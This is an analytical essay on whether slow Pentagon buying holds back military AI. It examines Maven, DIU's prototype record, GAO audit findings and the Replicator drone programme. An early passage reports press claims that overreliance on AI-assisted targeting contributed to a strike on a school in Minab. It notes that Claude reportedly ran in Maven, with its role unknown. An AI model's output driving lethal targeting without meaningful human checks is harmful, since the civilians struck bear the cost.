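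That question became urgent in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite media reports that Maven was a key part of the rapid targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

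One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek wrote that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, but its denial is compatible with much of what the officials reportedly said. If a database still listed the school as a military site, Maven could have processed the entry as designed, and the remaining question would be whether anyone had time to notice the mistake. A person approving targets at that pace may be able to check very little about each one, so "a human decided" and "the military relied too much on AI" could both be true. Without the Pentagon's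 findings, outsiders can't say how closely this matches what happened at Minab.

Responsibility is also hard to divide among the suppliers. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A company that sells a component may not see how the military uses it.

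The Pentagon has become less open about who manages Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent in November 2026 that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the programme. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who did, and the renamed office's website now lists only its top two officials. The programme's funding is also unclear to outsiders. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo on "Funding Palantir" in August, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that officials left many questions about it unanswered. Maven has crossed the valley of death, and the open questions are now who is accountable for its use and how well its users can check its output.

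## Is slow buying what holds military AI back?

The case for blaming slow buying has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Commercial companies already make AI that the armed forces could use.
2. The Pentagon buys more slowly than software changes, and more slowly than a young company can afford to wait.
3. This delay keeps AI out of use more than any technical limit does.
4. So if the Pentagon buys faster, the armed forces will use more AI.

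Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Someone could accept the first two and still think that many AI products aren't ready for war, or that military units couldn't put them to use even if they received them immediately.

"Slow buying" can mean that officials take too long to sign contracts, which is the problem CSOs and OTs mainly address. More broadly, it can mean that requirements, contracts and budgets run on separate timetables, so a company can have two of the three in place and go bankrupt waiting for the last.

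### Two suppliers make the case

Michael Weigand makes a version of the argument in *Transcending the Valley of Death*, an article in AFCEA's magazine, Signal. He has an obvious interest in the Pentagon buying faster, because he is co-founder and chief growth officer of Shift5, which sells technology for using the data that vehicles and weapon systems generate on board. The article is undated but seems to come from 2023, because it describes planning for the 2024 budget as nearly finished.

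Weigand writes that the valley of death is "littered with the remains of outstanding technologies" but doesn't name any, so the article mostly assumes the third premise. Its one example of AI at work supports the first premise. In Ukraine, software that analyses satellite images kept the army informed about Russian troop movements.

The article argues that the problem is wider than slow buying. Weigand calls requirements, acquisition and budgets a "trifecta", and says companies and officials should work on all three at once because different people control each. Weigand also criticises startups, which makes the account more balanced and useful than one that only blames a slow Pentagon. Many startups don't realise that the Pentagon needs a formal requirement before it buys, or that it keeps separate funds for research, procurement and maintenance. Weigand says officials, in turn, shouldn't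 let a company expect a purchase after a pilot if they have no money for one.

Palantir's chief technology officer was much harsher. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) called defence procurement "broken" and blamed monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Sankar said that buyer writes overly prescriptive requirements and makes five-year plans more typical of America's defeated enemies than of a capitalist country. A treatise attached to the testimony argues that no company could survive if it took two years to budget for its own projects. It proposes letting the Pentagon move money between projects within two months and giving the combatant commands perhaps 5% of the budget to spend themselves. These complaints are again more about requirements and budgets than about signing contracts.

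Palantir would gain from these changes, but it already ranks first in the treatise's table of defence companies by market value, at about $174 billion in December 2024. The system evidently didn't keep every newcomer out, although Palantir also has many commercial customers.

### A startup with 18 months of cash

An invented example shows why the two readings matter. A startup with enough cash for 18 months, including what it expects to earn from the trial, sends DIU a proposal on 1 January 2027. DIU signs an agreement in 90 days, and the prototype takes a year and works. By the start of April 2028, the company has three months of cash left.

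By April, the Pentagon has normally sent Congress its budget request for the next fiscal year, which starts in October 2028. The service that wants the software will probably have to ask for money in the budget for the following year, which starts in October 2029. The startup runs out of cash in July 2028, 15 months before that year begins.

If DIU had signed the agreement on the day the proposal arrived, the trial would have ended three months sooner, but the company would still have failed in July 2028. The budget causes the failure in this example, and signing faster only gives the company more time to look for other money.

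Something similar happened with a small underwater drone that DIU tested for the Navy. GAO reports in its February 2025 review of DIU that two companies completed prototypes in 2019 and one got a Navy production contract in 2023. DIU went ahead with another project, software that helps troops use open-source data, partly because its military partner had already planned funding for a follow-on purchase. That prototype was finished in 2023, and DIU reported a production agreement by November 2024. Planning the funding early seems to help, but two projects are too few to prove it.

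Weigand complained that DIU "rarely, if ever, has significant funding" for anything beyond seed money and prototypes. That was fair in 2023 but soon became outdated. DIU and its component offices had $87 million in the 2022 financial year, $185 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, including a new $589 million fund for fielding products. But the underlying problem remained. DIU's partners had paid more than 90% of the cost of its prototypes up to 2023, and large purchases still depend on the services' budgets. Beck (2025), then DIU's director, called the services "the true engines of scale" in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, and asked Congress to give them similarly flexible money.

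### What the auditors found at DIU

The best independent evidence on the second premise is GAO's review of the 450 prototype agreements that DIU awarded from 2016 to 2023. GAO found that 85% missed the 90-day target, averaging about 172 days. DIU officials told GAO that the target was an ideal they could not achieve soon. At 172 days, the invented startup would finish its prototype about a week before its cash ran out. So the second premise looks right even for DIU, whose purpose is to buy quickly.

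The third premise is harder to test. DIU reported that 62 agreements had led to production, or about 51% of the projects with at least one completed prototype. (Sixty-two is only 14% of 450, but that comparison is unfair, because some trials were still running and DIU often pays several companies to try different approaches to one problem.)

Knowing why the other half stopped would be useful. DIU officials said there were several reasons, and gave the example of a prototype that works but whose programme office can't secure long-term funding, which is Weigand's valley of death. Other prototypes presumably didn't work well enough, and we can't tell from the transition rate alone how many stopped for each reason. The officials also considered a rate of about 50% reasonable given the risks DIU takes. They have a point, because if nearly every prototype went into production, DIU would probably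 be choosing projects that were too safe.

Beck said the transition rate had risen to 56% by 2025. He defined a transition as a completed prototype that leads to a production or service contract. This is a sensible thing to count, but it doesn't measure how much troops use the product.

One of the six projects that GAO examined closely involved AI. Harmonious Rook uses commercial data to detect deliberate interference with satellite navigation, and officials said that three of its four prototypes were supporting military operations in November 2024. This is good evidence for the first premise. But DIU's military partner told GAO that the industry had changed so much that the partner would have struggled to pick the right supplier without DIU's expertise. A faster contract wouldn't have solved that problem and might have made a bad choice more likely.

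GAO's main criticism was that DIU couldn't tell whether it was succeeding. In 2023 DIU set out to solve the military's most critical problems at scale. It planned to set measurable targets by February 2024 but still had none that September. DIU agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it was already reviewing its projects with the services. In May 2025 DIU said a working group would set the targets. GAO lists all six recommendations as open, though its latest dated updates are from that month. DIU can show that it signs many agreements, but until it has such measures it can't show how far they have widened the use of AI.

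Reformers can reply with specific successes, and Beck's best example is a project to give Army companies small drones. DIU put in $15 million from its flexible fund, and the Army went from idea to initial fielding in six months. The average is two to five years under Middle Tier Acquisition, an existing fast track. This is DIU's own account, and "initial fielding" may mean only a few units. Still, the example supports the wide argument well, because DIU could spend the money without waiting for a new budget line.

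### Replicator

Replicator is the closest thing to an experiment on whether slow buying holds military AI back. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. Replicator focused mainly on drones and uncrewed boats, so it is an imperfect test for AI in general. But these systems depend on autonomy software, and a second round of selections emphasised software that lets different drones work together.

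Harvard's Belfer Center has published two studies of Replicator, neither fully independent. *Move Fast and Scale* is an insiders' history by Hicks, who founded Replicator, and Sherman, her speechwriter. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025) wrote *Is Replicator Replicable?* as Harvard students, drawing on 29 interviews. Harteveldt had spent a summer as special assistant to DIU's deputy director.

Identifying a military need and choosing systems to meet it normally takes one to two years, according to Hicks and Sherman. Replicator's team did it in about three months, partly by putting officials who would normally approve a document one after another on the same secure call. Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, and deliveries began within weeks of the public announcement in May 2024. The two-year programme cost about $1 billion.

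The choice of products also helps the reformers' case. Haley and colleagues note that one of the drones, the Switchblade 600, had existed since 2020, and that two others were already on DIU's list of approved drones. Senior officials saw such systems as "orphans" that the services neglected in favour of ships, jets and missiles. These drones were already available, but it took pressure from senior leaders to get them bought in quantity.

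The deliveries are less encouraging. Current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of systems, not thousands, around the August 2025 deadline. The Washington Times (2025) came to a similar view, and Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service for it too, although the exact number is classified. T.S. Allen, who had directed the project at DIU, nevertheless declared "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Officials told MeriTalk that DIU had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract.

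That defence weakens the narrow argument. If the Pentagon had contracts for thousands of drones but had received only hundreds, signing contracts was no longer the cause of the delay.

Funding was part of the problem. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, and Hicks and Sherman complain about this with some justification. Technical faults probably mattered too. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, relays a Wall Street Journal report that drones failed to launch in California tests, steering failed on uncrewed boats, and software made errors identifying objects. Mezha attributes the Pentagon's decision to take Replicator away from DIU to delays and technical problems. In its statement to The Washington Times, the Pentagon confirmed Replicator's move to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

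Haley and colleagues write that however fast the department buys a new system, the biggest bureaucratic hurdle to using it is everything the services must change around it, such as training, doctrine, staffing and facilities. Neither side talks about this obstacle enough. Replicator's speed made it worse in one respect, because nobody coordinated with the services before the announcement, and they started planning late for how to use the drones. The announcement surprised them, and they then learned that they would pay for much of Replicator, including $300 million that DIU needed from their existing programmes.

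Replicator's supporters told The Washington Times that its more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys. They may be right, and two years is a short time to judge. But the purpose of a new way of buying is to get equipment into use, and there is still little public evidence on whether it has done so.

### Readiness, testing, data and careers

Hicks and Sherman also report one of the few direct measurements of technical readiness. Before Replicator, the Pentagon tested promising projects in joint field experiments through a programme called the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve. Nine of the first 23 proved mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. The sample is small and not limited to AI, but Hicks oversaw the programme and wants faster buying, so she had no reason to make the technology look worse than it was. She and Sherman also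 accept that a valley of death is useful when it weeds out weaker ideas.

Testing is a separate limit on military AI. *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, a Signal report from an AFCEA conference, quotes the robotics professor and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings, who called putting generative AI inside weapons "the dumbest idea I have ever heard". Her main worry was that the government had reorganised and cut the office that would test it. She said 36 fighter pilots had died over three years during her time in the Navy, all because of problems that testing could have found.

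The test ranges are a problem too. The military built most of them for crewed aircraft and ships, and rules on interference limit how much it can jam GPS during a test, according to Haley and colleagues. Jamming has defeated some American products. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that autonomous drones from US startups were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam in Ukraine.

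Beck answers such worries by saying that officials should take more financial, procedural and reputational risk now to avoid greater risk in war. That is a reasonable case for less paperwork, but it doesn't answer Cummings, whose pilots died in aircraft the Navy had already accepted. Jane Pinelis of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory gave a better reply at the same conference when she said that teams should test AI early, often and in a repeatable way. Elliott's cell planned to test this way, which needn't slow a project much. Reformers can also point out that Russian countermeasures may make a drone in Ukraine obsolete within three months, so a product that spends years in testing may be useless when testing ends.

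Data causes a different kind of delay. In 2021 Hicks ordered the department to make its "heavily siloed" data accessible and compatible, but Haley and colleagues still described scattered data as an obstacle four years later. They also found that security rules and limited bandwidth prevent remote software updates to the Replicator drones, so the suppliers' technicians have to install them in person. An AI company might improve its model every week and still wait months to get the new version onto a drone in the Pacific. DIU tried to buy software separately from hardware so that more companies could improve it. This seems sensible, but it gives each supplier a reason to blame the other when something breaks.

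Security approvals also delay companies. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network, and staff and buildings need clearances for classified work. Beck said DIU had helped simplify the network approvals and fund shared secure rooms, and was piloting part-time access to security officers for small companies.

Reformers tend to treat network approvals, training, test ranges and data as part of the same slow buying system, and a startup running out of cash would probably agree. But the more problems "slow buying" covers, the weaker the argument becomes for particular reforms. Defined this broadly, slow buying very likely does hold military AI back, though CSOs and OTs would fix only a small part of it.

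The incentives of Pentagon staff may be the hardest part to change. Haley and colleagues write that programme officers put compliance first because they get more blame for a failure than credit for a quick success. Sankar adds that officers change jobs every two or three years, before they have learned much about a programme. Replicator got round this through Hicks, who read weekly progress reports and settled disputes herself. Several people told Haley and colleagues that her involvement mattered, and they conclude that the timetable would have been difficult or impossible without it. A deputy secretary can do that for only a few programmes at once. Hicks and Sherman quote a similar warning from the former manager of the programme that rushed mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan. The manager credited steady support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, and said most programmes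 could never have both.
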